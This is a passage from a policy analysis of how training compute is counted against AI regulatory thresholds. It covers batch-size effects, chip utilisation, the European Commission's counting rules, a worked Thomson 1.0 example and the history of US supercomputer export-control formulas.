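McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this means for a whole training run. In their model, an update achieves half of the best possible improvement when the noise is about as large as the gradient. The batch size at which this happens is roughly the critical batch size, Bc. With a batch of size B, the share of the best possible improvement is B/(B + Bc). The run therefore needs (B + Bc)/B times as many updates, or steps, as it would with perfect gradients. Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the amount of data, and for a given model the operations are proportional to the data. This leads to two formulas for reaching a given loss:

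Steps = minimum steps × (1 + Bc/B)

Operations = minimum operations × (1 + B/Bc)

A training run comes close to the minimum number of steps when its batches are very large and to the minimum number of operations when they are very small, so it cannot come close to both.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Operations, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| one-tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
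| half of critical | 3 | 1.5 |
| critical | 2 | 2 |
| twice critical | 1.5 | 3 |
| ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

At the critical batch size, a training run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of operations. At ten times that size, it takes close to the minimum number of steps but eleven times the minimum number of operations.

The derivation assumes a simple training method and a well-chosen learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. McCandlish and colleagues tested the formulas on eight kinds of task, from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. For most tasks, they trained models at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each, and the formulas usually fitted the results well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small image model to probably more than 10 million observations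 for the full game of Dota. It typically grew at least tenfold during a run, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same.

They also expected reinforcement learning to have larger critical batch sizes than ordinary training, because chance events in the environment add noise and it is hard to tell which action earned a reward. The Dota result fits this expectation. If the same is true of today's language models, developers can spread the reinforcement learning stage over more chips before the extra operations become substantial.

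### What the extra operations do to a threshold

Suppose training a model would take 6 × 10^24 operations with tiny batches. At the critical batch size it would take twice as many, 1.2 × 10^25, which puts the model above the European threshold of 10^25 although it is no more capable. The same would happen to any model whose minimum training compute is between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25. If such a model lacks the capability of concern, the larger batch makes it a false positive.

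Counting operations more carefully would not solve this problem. Heim and Koessler prefer to calculate operations from the architecture and the data, but that count still includes the extra operations in a large batch, because those operations process new text. To subtract them, a regulator would have to know the critical batch size for that run, and measuring it takes additional training.

The same formulas suggest a way to get a false negative. A developer with a budget of 9 × 10^24 operations could use batches of one-tenth the critical size and match a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations at the critical size, but it would need 5.5 times as many steps. If each step took the same time, a three-month run would last more than 16 months, and by then better algorithms would probably let competitors save as many operations.

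Cost limits how far a developer is likely to increase the batch size. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, the example model costs about $4 million to train with tiny batches, $8 million at the critical size and $46 million at ten times the critical size. A developer in a hurry might well pay double, but would need an unusual reason to pay eleven times as much for the same model.

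### How the critical batch size grows

These formulas are of little use for a large run unless its critical batch size is known. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured the critical batch size for language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model at many batch sizes and recorded how many steps it took to reach a target loss. Their definition of critical batch size, the size at which a run needs 20% more data than it would with small batches, is stricter than that of McCandlish and colleagues.

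By this definition, the critical batch size was about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest. McCandlish's definition is the batch size at which the data needed would double. On Zhang and colleagues' fitted curves, that is about 1.1 million tokens for the smallest model and 5.7 million for the largest. The choice of definition can affect whether a model crosses the European threshold. At Zhang's critical batch size, the example model would need 7.2 × 10^24 operations and stay below it.

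The larger models had also trained on more data, so Zhang and colleagues varied model size and data separately. With the data fixed at 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only with the 0.087 power of model size, or about 22% for a tenfold larger model. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, it grew with about the 0.47 power of the data, so ten times the data roughly tripled it. A developer that trains on more text can therefore use more chips efficiently, but one that only makes the model bigger can increase the batch size only slightly before losing efficiency.

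Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had conjectured slower growth. As a model gets closer to the true pattern of the text, detecting its remaining errors takes more samples. They inferred that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a larger model or more data could still remove. When developers increase model size and data in balance, the reducible loss falls with about the sixth root of compute, so the critical batch size should grow with that root.

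A rough check favours Zhang's result, at least for small models. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) quotes a standard formula for predicting loss from model size and data. By that formula, quadrupling the data lowers the reducible loss of a 302-million-parameter model by about a fifth, so the conjecture predicts a critical batch size about 25% larger. Zhang's fit gives an increase of 92%.

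For much larger models, the two rules are closer together than this suggests. If data grows with the square root of compute, a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times as much data, and the critical batch size grows by a factor of 3.0 under Zhang's rule and 2.2 under the conjecture. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also cite an estimate from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with an exponent of 0.33 for compute, which gives a factor of 4.6. They did not use it as their baseline, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were trained on more data than is optimal for their size.

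Under all three rules, the critical batch size grows more slowly than the data. A developer that keeps its batch at the critical size will therefore need more steps as its runs get larger. For a hundredfold increase in compute, it will need about 3.4 times as many under Zhang's rule and 4.6 times as many under the conjecture. It could instead increase the batch tenfold and keep the number of steps about the same. If the batch started at a fifth of McCandlish's critical size, the number of operations would rise from 20% above the minimum to 68% above it under Zhang's rule and 93% under the conjecture. Larger runs may therefore waste more operations than smaller ones, but the waste grows slowly.

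### Changing the batch size during training

A single critical batch size for a whole run is an average. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They took saved copies of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, from different points in training and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They then looked for the largest batch size whose loss was no more than 0.01 worse than with smaller batches.

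The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models, which fits Zhang's finding that model size matters little. McCandlish and colleagues had proposed a shortcut, which was to estimate the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients. Those estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude, so a regulator could not rely on them to correct a developer's count.

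Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1B model in three ways, each on about 660 billion tokens. One run used batches of 1,024 documents throughout, and another used 4,096. The third started at 1,024 and doubled the batch size twice during training.

| Batch size in documents | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on correct answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | none | 2.549 | 1.000 |
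| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

All three runs used the same number of operations, so any waste would appear as a higher loss. Training loss was only 0.002 higher in the run with the largest batches than in the run with the smallest. By the formula Schaipp quotes, about 5% more data would make up the difference. With only one run of each kind, a gap this small could be due to chance.

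The last column is less favourable to large batches. It measures how well the models predicted the correct answers to sets of test questions, and the run with the largest batches was about 2% worse than the run with the smallest. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of model, which predicts what users of a service will do next. The critical batch size was about 570 for loss, but only about a third of that for measures of how well the model ranked its top suggestions. If language models behave similarly, batches that look harmless by loss may do more harm to the capabilities that a law is meant to regulate.

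### The best batch size and the critical batch size

The 2018 formula is flawed for very small batches because it implies that the smallest possible batch is the most efficient. Schaipp points out that this conflicts with results from AdamW, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates). With AdamW, very small batches also waste data, and the best batch size grows with the amount of data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this optimal batch size, which gives the best final model, from the critical batch size, which concerns the trade-off between speed and efficiency.

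Schaipp proposes a formula in which the loss has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. For a fixed amount of data, a larger batch reduces the batch-size term but raises the steps term, because it leaves fewer steps. The best batch size balances the two effects. When fitted to 246 results from published training runs, the formula gives a best batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 100 billion training tokens, that is about 1.1 million tokens.

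This makes evasion with tiny batches even less attractive, because a run below the best batch size takes more time and more operations. It also means the exact choice matters little near the best size. Schaipp estimates that developers can vary the batch size over a roughly fourfold range, such as from half the best size to twice it, and waste at most 5% of their compute. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found similar tolerance with a different training method. Across batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens, the best loss changed by no more than about 0.004.

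A better optimiser can change both the best batch size and the number of operations a run needs. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, and found that Muon reached a given loss sooner. Schaipp cites this paper as evidence that Muon allows larger batches. But the paper also warns against comparing the critical batch sizes of two optimisers by looking for the bend in each curve, because the bend is hard to define. For a threshold, the relevant figure is the total number of operations each optimiser needs at the batch size the developer uses.

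### Batch sizes in large training runs

Researchers who run small experiments can simply stay on the safe side. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the experimenters took Zhang's critical batch size, subtracted 20% and rounded down to a power of two. Companies training the largest models have more reason to use large batches, because they have many more chips to keep busy and want to finish within months. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, collected the batch sizes that developers have published:

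| Model | Tokens per update |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 32,000, rising to 3.2 million |
| PaLM 540B | 1 million, rising to 4.2 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 4 million, rising to 16 million |
| Kimi K2 | 67 million throughout |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | rising to 94.4 million |

The largest batch in the table is about 30 times GPT-3's. Whether that is wasteful depends on how much the critical batch size has grown, and nobody has published a direct measurement of it for runs of this size. Zhang's largest run used about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/50,000 of the European threshold.

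A rough estimate is possible for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, because Moonshot published its batch size (67 million tokens) and the amount of training data (15.5 trillion tokens). Kimi K2 had about 630 times as much data as Zhang's largest model, which had a doubling point of 5.7 million tokens. Scaling up from that point, Kimi K2's critical batch size would be about 118 million tokens under Zhang's rule, or about 49 million under the sixth-root conjecture if data grows with the square root of compute. Kimi K2 would then have used 1.6 times the minimum number of operations under Zhang's rule and 2.4 times under the conjecture. The true figure may be lower, because Kimi K2 used a variant of the Muon optimizer and Zhang's models did not.

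For the same amount of data, Llama 3's largest batch of 16 million tokens would add 14% to 33% to the minimum, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro's largest would multiply it by 1.8 to 2.9. These are long extrapolations, but they suggest that the waste in large runs is usually about a factor of two or less, and that a factor of three is possible.

Developers can recover some of the waste by changing the batch size during the run, as most developers in the table did. Li and colleagues derived the best schedule mathematically and tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters, where it improved compute efficiency by 6% to 15% over a constant batch size. That saving is useful to a company but would rarely change which side of a threshold a model falls on.

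A factor of two is also small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, and it equals about six months' growth in training compute. If almost every large developer wastes a similar share of its compute, a legislature can allow for this by setting the threshold a little higher, but that won't correct for differences between developers. A developer that uses 2.4 times the minimum compute will have twice as much counted toward the threshold as one that uses 1.2 times the minimum for an equally capable model.

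## Idle chips, repeated work and the rules for counting operations

Any count includes the extra operations from large batches, but the effect of idle time and repeated work on the total depends on the method of counting. Most clusters run well below their peak speed, and some of the operations they perform repeat earlier ones. Two honest estimates of the same training run can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

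### Why chips sit idle

Engineers usually measure utilisation as model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. They work out how many operations the model's design requires per token, multiply by the number of tokens the cluster processes each second, and divide by the cluster's peak speed. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position. Clusters fall short of peak speed partly because each chip can't always fetch numbers from memory as fast as it could process them. Chips also lose time waiting for each other, and that loss tends to grow as more chips are used.

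Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues measured this on up to 2,048 H100 chips in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model and gave every added chip its own share of text, so the batch grew with the cluster. Each chip stored only part of the parameters and had to collect the rest from the other chips during each step. On small clusters, the chips could do this while they calculated. Beyond 128 chips, collecting the parameters took longer than the calculations, so the chips had to wait. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, each chip's speed fell by 37%, so sixteen times as many chips did only about ten times as much work per second.

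The loss was greater when the batch stayed the same size. With 32 texts per batch, utilisation fell from 40% on 16 chips to less than 15% on 256, because each chip had too little to calculate. The larger cluster had 16 times as many chips but was less than six times as fast.

Idle chips still use electricity. In the first experiment, power per chip fell by only 6% between 128 and 2,048 chips, while speed per chip fell by 37%. Anyone who used the ratio of operations to electricity at 128 chips to estimate operations at 2,048 chips would overstate the count by about half.

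These losses are large partly because the models were small for the number of chips. A bigger model gives each chip more to calculate between exchanges of data. In a theoretical model of a three-month training run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that moving data starts to lower utilisation seriously only above about 10^28 operations, a hundred times California's threshold.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,384 H100 chips. Training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, calculated from the model's design and training data. The cluster would have needed 27 days at peak speed and 68 days at 40% utilisation. Newer figures are scarce because most developers say little about how they train their models.

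### The Commission's two methods

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method starts from the chips:

Operations = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The architecture method starts from the model's design. For a standard large language model it is roughly:

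Operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission gives an example of each method. By the architecture method, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. For another model, the Commission had only the developer's figure of 370,000 H100-hours, so it assumed 50% utilisation and got about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Utilisation between 20% and 60% would put the total between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23.

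That uncertainty can make it unclear whether a law applies. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days. At peak speed they would perform 1.56 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold of 10^26. At 40% utilisation they would perform 6.2 × 10^25, which is below it. Utilisation would have to exceed 64% for the run to cross the threshold. A regulator that knew only the number of chips and the dates could easily mistake the run at 40% utilisation for one the law covers. In Europe the mistake would make no difference, since even 20% utilisation gives three times the threshold of 10^25.

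The architecture method avoids this problem because its formula doesn't include idle time. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active parameters. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the words of a text to each other, and this computation grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the formula's result was only about 6% lower than that of a more detailed calculation.

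### Work done twice

The 6 in the formula comes from two passes through the model. The forward pass produces a prediction and takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass calculates the gradient and takes about four. It uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take a lot of memory to store. To save memory, a developer can discard the activations and recalculate them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them takes a second forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter for each token to eight. A model that needs 8 × 10^24 operations without recalculation would then take about 1.07 × 10^25. The Commission lets developers leave this recalculation out of their count, so the model would stay below the European threshold.

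A hardware estimate includes recalculated activations if its utilisation figure is based on every operation the chips performed. MFU is based only on the operations that the model's design requires, so an estimate that uses MFU leaves out recalculated activations and should match the architecture method. The Commission's formula uses "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" and does not specify which kind.

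Failures also cause repeated work. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and after a breakdown they return to the latest copy and redo the steps since then. Erben and colleagues report that chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, and that this lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%, or less than two minutes per failure. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, they expect a failure about every 30 minutes, so the same loss per failure would come to about 6%. *Reviser* (2026), which describes language models that edit their own text, reports a similar share for a much smaller project, with about 610 chip-hours of training, excluding about 33 hours that were restarted or rolled back. The Commission's guidance on what to count does not mention restarts. A developer could reasonably exclude the lost steps, since they did not contribute to the final model.

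Abandoned runs and experiments can use far more compute than restarts. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), a small project on checking AI agents against written rules, preliminary and abandoned work raised the total to an estimated two to three times the reported figure. The Commission excludes failed experiments and research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. Erben and colleagues agree, because they see such work as a contribution to the field, like published research. But private experiments mostly help the company that runs them. A company that tries a hundred training recipes will probably get a better model from its final run than one that tries two, even if both final runs use the same number of operations. Excluding experiments therefore makes false negatives somewhat more likely.

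| Kind of computing | Hardware method | Architecture method | Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time | excluded if utilisation is correct | excluded | no operations to count |
| Extra operations from large batches | included | included | counted |
| Recalculated activations | depends on the kind of utilisation | excluded | may be left out |
| Steps redone after a failure | included if their hours are | excluded unless their tokens count twice | not mentioned |
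| Failed experiments | included if their hours are | excluded | may be left out |

### A real calculation: Thomson 1.0

In 2026 the information company Thomson Reuters released Thomson 1.0, a pair of language models for legal, tax and news work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) published a calculation by the Commission's hardware method in *Thomson*. They built the larger model from Qwen3.5-397B, a published Chinese model, rather than training it from scratch. They used Nvidia B200 chips, which have a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second.

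| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Grading in stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 | 35% | 5.8 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
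| Grading in stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 56% | 2.0 × 10^22 |

The total is 4.6 × 10^23 operations, but it would be 7.1 × 10^23 if the chips had run at peak speed throughout. During reinforcement learning, 32 separate chips ran a language model that graded the answers. These chips account for about 6% of the total, and about 10% of the total for the smaller Thomson model.

Developers could easily disagree about whether to count those chips. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train a grading model but does not say whether to count the compute used to run one. Researchers who count operations from a model's design also differ on whether to include grading. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up three parts of reinforcement learning: generating the answers, running them through a reference copy of the model, and updating the model. These take about two,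 two and six operations per parameter for each token, or ten in all, so the standard formula would miss two-fifths of the work. This count leaves out grading, but *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), another study of reasoning models, includes calls to the grading model.

Two of Thomson's utilisation figures, those for the two stages of reinforcement learning, are very uncertain. Chen and colleagues measured utilisation on the smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. Their measurements also varied widely, at 35% plus or minus 16.5 points and 56% plus or minus 19.3 points. If both figures were off by those margins in the same direction, the total would change by about 16%.

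The 85% figure for further pretraining matters more. It is far above the usual range for MFU, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they measured it. At 40%, the total would be 3.3 × 10^23 operations. The architecture method could settle the question. The model has 17 billion active parameters, so 2.5 × 10^23 operations would correspond to about 2.5 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues describe this check but don't give a result.

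The biggest omission is the training of Qwen3.5-397B. The Commission says a model's total should include the compute that went into any existing parameters it starts from. If Qwen3.5-397B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount in the Commission's examples, its pretraining took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, eight times Thomson's reported total. With that compute included, Thomson's total would still be below the European threshold, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 22.

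Much of the spending on development falls outside the count. Chen and colleagues estimate that the larger model's final training run cost under $450,000, while the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff. Most of the $40 million went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse.

### Modified models in Europe and California

Under a separate European rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot find out the original's compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations if the original has high-impact capabilities and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. On the estimate for Qwen above, Thomson Reuters used about an eighth of the original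 compute, so it would not become a provider. If it didn't know Qwen's compute, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 operations, and Thomson Reuters would have used 14 times that amount.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. This wording leaves open whether the grading chips count, and the definition does not mention utilisation, repeated work, synthetic data or a margin of error.

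The wording also leaves it unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model is covered. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to a published model that took 9.9 × 10^25. The new total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company has used only 2% of that amount. It could argue that it has built a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, and that the act's duties therefore don't apply to it.

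### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If the data is not public, the Commission counts the operations that generated it, including those for samples that the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 count.

Counting the operations used to generate training data can raise the total a great deal. Suppose the model that generates the data is the same size as the one being trained, and the developer keeps one token in ten. Generating ten tokens takes about 20 operations per parameter, and training on the one that is kept takes 6. The Commission's count is therefore about 26, more than four times the 6 given by the standard formula.

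Erben and colleagues recommended leaving most synthetic data out of the count, although they acknowledged that the preamble to the AI Act lists it among the things to include. A company can reuse such data for other models or buy it from someone else, and they saw no reason to treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. They would count generated data only if it depends on the current state of the model being trained, as with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Working out a move took about 500 times as many operations as training on it, so counting only the training would leave out nearly all the operations.

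The Commission's rule fits the purpose of the threshold better, because filtering generated data is a way to turn compute into capability. But the rule does not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, since developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. Two identical models trained on the same data could therefore have very different compute totals, depending on whether the data is public. A developer close to the threshold might lower its count by publishing its data.

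### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can store numbers using more or fewer binary digits (bits). Halving the number of bits makes each number less precise but typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues support this because a model trained with 32-bit operations is only marginally better than one trained with as many 16-bit operations.

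Lower precision makes it easier to reach a threshold. If the peak speed in the earlier example is for 16-bit numbers, each of the 20,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the chips would then perform 1.24 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and cross California's threshold. It is correct to count the additional operations, since they are nearly as useful as the others. Using the 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run would wrongly halve the estimate. When a run mixes formats and the operations in each can't be separated, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

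Equal counting is harder to apply to more extreme methods. BitNet, an experimental design, stores most parameters in one bit each and replaces multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the standard formula might fall to 0.16 for such a model, but they derived that figure from BitNet's energy savings, not its number of operations. A multiplication and an addition count the same under the Commission's rule, so removing the multiplications would only about halve the total. If the standard formula gives 10^26 operations for a run, the energy-based figure would be about 2.7 × 10^24, below even the European threshold. The halved total would be about five times that threshold.

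The European law may also have a gap because it sets its threshold in floating-point operations. A developer that trained a model mostly using integer arithmetic could argue that few of its operations count. That argument would fail in California, where the definition covers "integer or floating-point operations".

### Checking a developer's figure

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%, but they must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could be within this margin even if the true total is 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

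The choice of method can make a bigger difference than that. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, a developer has a reason to prefer the first, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean, which in this example is about 9.5 × 10^24. (An annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, but the results differ by only about 1%.) Reporting both would also help to expose mistakes, since developers would need to explain a large gap. The Commission did not adopt this proposal.

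Erben and colleagues would also have let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total. If a developer left those activities out altogether, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could be reported as about 9.6 × 10^24. This matters little for a run far above the threshold, but it gives a developer close to the threshold some choice over its legal status.

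Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them. California may address this when it reviews its definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether developers can tell simply and early if a model is covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

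A meter on the chip could replace estimates of utilisation. H100 chips already have counters that record their operations, but their designers meant them for finding faults, and a determined developer could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even a perfect meter would include recalculated activations and failed experiments in its total, so someone would still have to subtract whatever operations the law excludes to get the legal count.

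## Whether a compute measure should depend on how chips are connected

Slow links between chips make a training run take longer but don't change its total number of operations. They matter more to a law that limits a computer's speed, because a thousand processors work a thousand times as fast as one only if data reaches them in time. US export officials faced this problem decades before anyone proposed compute thresholds for AI. They wanted to keep supercomputers away from countries that might use them to design weapons, so they needed a single number for the power of any machine, however its parts were connected.

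### The first formula for parallel machines

From 1991 to 2006 that number was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. A technical note in the export regulations set out the calculation in three steps. The exporter first worked out how many operations each processor could perform per microsecond. It then multiplied that rate by 1/3 + w/96, where w is the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. Finally, it combined the processors:

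CTP = P₁ + C₂ × P₂ + … + Cₙ × Pₙ

Each P is the adjusted speed of one processor, starting with the fastest, and each C is a multiplier that reduces it. If the processors shared a memory, C was 0.75. If they had separate memories, C was 0.75 for the second to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. If a processor's links carried less than 20 megabytes per second, C fell further in proportion, so links of 10 megabytes per second halved it.

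For identical processors with separate memories, the formula gives these ratings as a share of their combined speed:

| Processors | Links of 20 megabytes per second or more | Links of 10 megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76% | 39% |
| 64 | 68% | 35% |
| 256 | 51% | 26% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 18% |

(The regulations spared the second to twelfth processors the reduction for slow links if each was faster than 50 Mtops. The table leaves this out.)

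These percentages amount to an official guess at parallel efficiency. The guess was low for Sandia's 1,024-processor machine, which had reached at least 49% efficiency on problems of fixed size and far more on problems that were made larger as processors were added. No fixed set of discounts could match both results, because efficiency depended on the problem as well as the hardware.

The formula also treated links crudely. The reduction stopped at 20 megabytes per second, so a machine with links ten times faster was rated no higher. The formula left out latency, the delay before a message arrives.

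### Clusters of ordinary computers

Technology soon overtook the thresholds based on CTP. In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), then the Commerce Department's export control office, raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 Mtops. A year later the government commissioned a study of whether the policy could still work. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, looked for a range of workable thresholds. The bottom was the speed of the fastest computers whose spread the government could not prevent, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. The top was the speed required by the least demanding military uses that still needed something faster, around 7,000 Mtops. They expected the bottom to pass 16,000 Mtops before the end of the decade.

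Whether the government could control a computer depended a lot on how companies sold it. Some small machines were sold by the thousand through dealers and had empty slots where owners could add processors. The manufacturer might know where each machine was but not how powerful it had become.

Clusters were even harder to control, because users could build them from ordinary workstations, a standard network such as Ethernet, and free software, none of which was rare enough to restrict. Goodman and colleagues reported that about 16 workstations could match a more tightly integrated machine for a considerable number of applications. But the clusters' networks were 10 to 100 times worse in bandwidth (the amount of data they carry per second) and latency. Clusters therefore did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and poorly on problems such as weather prediction,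 in which processors must keep exchanging results.

Under the CTP regulations, exporters were not to add up the ratings of computers joined by a local network, so a cluster had no combined rating. Goodman and colleagues thought this avoided the problem without solving it. They also objected more broadly that CTP treated any two machines with the same rating as equally useful for every purpose, although one might lack the memory or the links that a particular weapons program needed.

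Goodman and colleagues suggested starting from the dangerous applications instead. Officials would list them and work out what each required in raw speed, memory, bandwidth, latency and other features. A machine would need a licence if it came close to meeting the requirements of any one application, and a weakness in one feature could offset a strength in another. This would have been more accurate than CTP, but it depended on data about military computing that they described as inadequate and often nonexistent.

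The policy changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995 drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*. The government continued to use CTP and kept raising the levels. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the level for high-performance computers rose from 28,000 to 190,000 Mtops in December 2003.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States replaced the CTP formula in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives several reasons. CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at, so it overstated those processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which are expensive machines that apply one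 instruction to a whole list of numbers. The military valued vector supercomputers more.

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is simpler:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind, which roughly reflects the share of peak speed that each kind achieved on real applications. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion adjusted operations per second, and the control level was 0.75. The formula no longer included discounts for large machines and slow links. Officials had considered formulas that included the bandwidth of memory or links, but these were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

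The connections between processors still affected which ones were added together. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a cluster joined by an industry-standard network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, had the same rating as its fastest computer. If the cluster instead used a special high-performance network designed by the manufacturer, every processor counted.

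The guide's examples show how much this distinction affected ratings. It rates a computer with four 2.6-gigahertz Opteron processors at 0.00624, and gives the same rating to a cluster of any number of these computers connected by Ethernet. It rates a Cray XT3 with 4,096 Opterons of the same speed, connected by Cray's own network, at 6.39. An Ethernet cluster of 1,024 of the four-processor computers would have the same peak speed as the Cray but a rating about a thousand times lower.

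Some of that gap was reasonable, because the Cray could do work that an Ethernet cluster could not. But what officials could control shaped the rule as much as the machines' capabilities did. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and it took these clusters into account when it set the level at 0.75.

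APP would be a poor measure for AI. Developers train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP excludes. Many AI clusters also use InfiniBand, which the 2006 guide treated as too ordinary to count.

### Link speed in the chip rules of 2022 and 2023

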